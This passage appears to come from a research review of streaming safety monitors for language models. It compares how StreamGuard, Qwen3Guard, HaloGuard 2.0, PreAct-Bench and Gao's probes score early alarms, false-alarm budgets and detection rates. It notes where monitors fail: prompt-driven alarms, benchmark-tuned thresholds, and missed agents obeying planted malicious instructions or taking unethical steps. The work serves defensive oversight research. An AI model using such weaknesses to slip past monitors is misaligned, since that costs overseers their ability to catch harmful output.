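De Negri and colleagues tested only loops and left harmful content to future work. They suggest that for harmful content the budget might limit missed failures instead of false alarms, because missing a harmful response can do more harm than interrupting a safe one. Existing tests of harmful-content monitors account for timing, but they differ in how they score early alarms.

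StreamGuard's test uses 813 unsafe responses in which annotators marked the unsafe sentence but not the first unsafe token. Because these sentences often begin with neutral words, Kavumba and colleagues count the first alarm as on time if it comes at or before the end of the sentence. According to De Negri and colleagues, Qwen3Guard's test counts an alarm as a hit only if it falls inside the unsafe sentence, and reports earlier alarms separately.

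| First alarm | PREWARN | StreamGuard's test | Qwen3Guard's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the unsafe sentence | early warning | on time | no credit |
| In the sentence, before the first harmful token | early warning | on time | hit |
| In the sentence, after the first harmful token | detection | on time | hit |
| After the sentence | detection | late | not a hit |

The third row matters most to a user. If a sentence has 30 tokens and the harm begins at the eighth, StreamGuard's test counts an alarm at token 29 as on time, even though 22 harmful or potentially harmful tokens have already appeared.

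StreamGuard is on time by this rule for 92.6% of responses, the figure reported earlier. Kavumba and colleagues get 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which also misses more responses altogether (7.9%, against 4.9% for StreamGuard). As in AERIC's trigger tests, a guard that fired immediately on everything would get 100%. But the two guards raise false alarms on about the same share of difficult safe responses (4.5% and 4.6%), so StreamGuard's higher score doesn't seem to come from firing more readily.

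In 91% of the responses, the unsafe sentence is the first one. A monitor that warned before that sentence would have to rely on the prompt alone. The test can therefore show whether a guard acts quickly, but it includes few responses that start safely and turn harmful after a paragraph or two. Early warning would be hardest and most useful in those responses.

### An early alarm that came from the prompt

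*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) tests that kind of response. Its guard is a small model from the company Astroware AI that scores another model's text token by token. The guard raises an alarm if one token's score reaches 0.975 or if two consecutive scores reach 0.70. The training data labels tokens before the onset "safe" and tokens from the onset onward "unsafe". The guard therefore learns to detect harm once it begins, and training treats an alarm before the onset as an error.

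For the timing test, the developers generated 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. On the harmful responses, the first version of the guard raised its first alarm a median of 40 tokens before the onset, which counts as an early warning under PREWARN's definition.

The safe twins show that it wasn't foresight:

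| Where the first version raised an alarm | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only on the harmful response | 13.9% |
| On both responses | 45.8% |
| On neither | 40.4% |
| Only on the safe response | 0% |

When the guard raised an alarm on a harmful response, it also raised one on the paired safe response to the same prompt 77% of the time. Lenin and colleagues conclude that its alarms depended mostly on the prompt. They attribute this to the training data, where only 2.2% of unsafe responses contained any safe text before the harm. A guard trained on such data can do well without using the response.

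If PREWARN is applied to harmful content, the false-alarm budget would expose a guard like this only if the healthy responses included safe answers to dangerous-looking prompts. If researchers set the threshold on everyday conversations, the guard would raise few false alarms there and many "early warnings" on harmful responses. The loop study is less vulnerable to this problem because each model answered every prompt ten times, so a prompt that produces loops can also supply healthy responses.

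The developers then trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new responses, mostly matched pairs, and averaged its weights with the original's. Such pairs can easily leak the label. In an earlier attempt, different models wrote the safe and harmful responses, so the guard could learn to recognise each model's style. The share of pairs it handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. In the final data, the same model writes both responses in a pair. It generates the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the exact point where the harm begins is known without a judge, but the result may not resemble how a real response goes wrong.

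The released guard has an average F1 of 83.6 on those benchmarks, up from 72.8. Two choices inflate this figure. The developers tuned the alarm thresholds on the benchmarks themselves, which they estimate added about 0.3 points. They also used the guard's mistakes on the benchmarks to decide what new training data to write. They removed near-copies of the test items, but the training data still targets those tests, and changing the thresholds does not correct for that.

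The benchmarks count an alarm at any token, so again they don't reward timing. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the weights improves the benchmark score but makes the guard worse at catching harm that starts mid-response. They advise operators who care more about catching harm early to give the newer model more weight in the average.

### Agent records cut before the first unethical step

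Researchers can also test early warning by removing everything from the moment the failure begins, so that no monitor can get credit for a late alarm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this with records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Each record stops before the first openly unethical step, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will take one.

People do well on *PreAct-Bench*, averaging 0.907 on its main score, PFF(100). Gemma3-27B, a language model prompted to read the records, gets 0.839. A linear probe trained on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B gets 0.774, even though that model is much larger. Guard models do poorly, which *PreAct-Bench* attributes to their training on openly adversarial examples. The gap between the prompted model and the probe suggests that much of the evidence is in the visible record. It doesn't show that the hidden states lack the information, because the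 two methods differ in several ways.

According to De Negri and colleagues, the test uses balanced pairs of records and sets no limit on false alarms. Because the pairs are balanced, half of the agents go on to misbehave, presumably far more than in ordinary use. The test shows that people and models can often anticipate misconduct, but an operator would still need to know how many well-behaved agents the monitor would interrupt.

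### Good rankings and poor alarms

A monitor can rank cases very well and still catch few of them within a strict budget. Suppose a test has 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses with these invented scores:

| Score | Unsafe responses | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 90 |

The 60 highest-scoring unsafe responses score higher than all 100 safe ones, and the other 40 score higher than 90 of them, so the AUROC is (6,000 + 3,600)/10,000 = 0.96. Ten safe responses score 0.7, so if at most 5% of safe responses may trigger a false alarm, the threshold has to be above 0.7, and the monitor catches only 60% of the unsafe responses. If the limit were 10%, it could catch them all.

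Gao documents this gap on real data in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. One monitor combines hidden states with text features to recognise high-stakes requests, such as those about a medical emergency. Its AUROC is 0.957, but it detects 64.2% of these requests at a threshold meant for a 5% budget and 74.2% at a 10% budget.

Only 0.7% of the other requests raised an alarm in the test, so the threshold was stricter than the 5% budget required. This is because Gao requires 95% confidence that the *true* false-alarm rate is within the budget, whereas PREWARN accepts any threshold whose *observed* rate is. With only 69 calibration examples, Gao had to set the threshold at the highest score among them. More examples would allow a lower threshold, and with the full 5% budget in use, the monitor's detection rate would probably be higher than 64.2%.

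The minimum number of examples follows from a short calculation. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent safe examples. The true false-alarm rate can exceed 5% only if all m examples happen to come from the lower-scoring 95% of safe cases, which has a probability of at most 0.95^m. This falls below 5% when m is 59. A 1% budget needs 299 examples. One of Gao's tests, on agents that use a web application, had only 23, so it set no threshold at all, despite an AUROC of up to 0.874. (PREWARN's looser rule did little harm in the loop study, which had thousands of healthy validation responses. At the 5% budget, the probes' false-alarm rates on the main test set were between 4.5% and 5.6%.)

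A small gain in AUROC can also accompany a large gain in detection, so AUROC alone can understate the value of the hidden states. On the high-stakes requests, text features alone have an AUROC of 0.940 and a detection rate of 37.8% at the 5% setting. Adding the hidden states raises the AUROC by only 0.017 but the detection rate by 26 percentage points, with false alarms still below 1%.

In another test, Gao used hidden states to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions planted in its data. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts but, at the 5% setting, detected none of the 38 cases in which at least one attempt was unsafe. Other monitors, set to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, raised them in 19% to 20%. The calibration cases were apparently too different from the test cases, and choosing the threshold more carefully would not have revealed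 this in advance.

### One budget for many checks

A monitor that runs during decoding gets many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check on a safe response has a false-alarm rate p, and the n checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a monitor checks a safe response 50 times, and each check independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance that it interrupts the response is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. To keep that chance at 5%, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1%.

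In practice, checks on neighbouring tokens aren't independent. If the monitor misclassifies a safe paragraph, it will probably flag many tokens in it, and these count as a single interruption. Gao notes that without an assumption about how the checks are related, the false-alarm rate per response can lie anywhere from p to np, which is 1% to 50% in this example. An operator can therefore infer very little from the false-alarm rate per token about how many responses the monitor would interrupt.

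PREWARN avoids the problem by counting healthy responses that contain any alarm. Each response counts once, no matter how many of its tokens the monitor flags or how closely their scores are related. This is a strict test. In the loop study, random alarms can flag only about one token in 10,000 if they are to appear in no more than 5% of healthy responses.

False alarms may need to be counted over more than a single response, because an agent may try the same task several times and a false alarm on any attempt could interrupt the user's work. With ten independent attempts and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. In the planted-instructions test, where each task has ten attempts, Gao therefore sets the threshold using the highest score among a task's safe attempts. An operator whose agent runs each task only once would need to recalibrate the monitor,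 since a limit on false alarms across ten attempts is stricter than the same limit on one.
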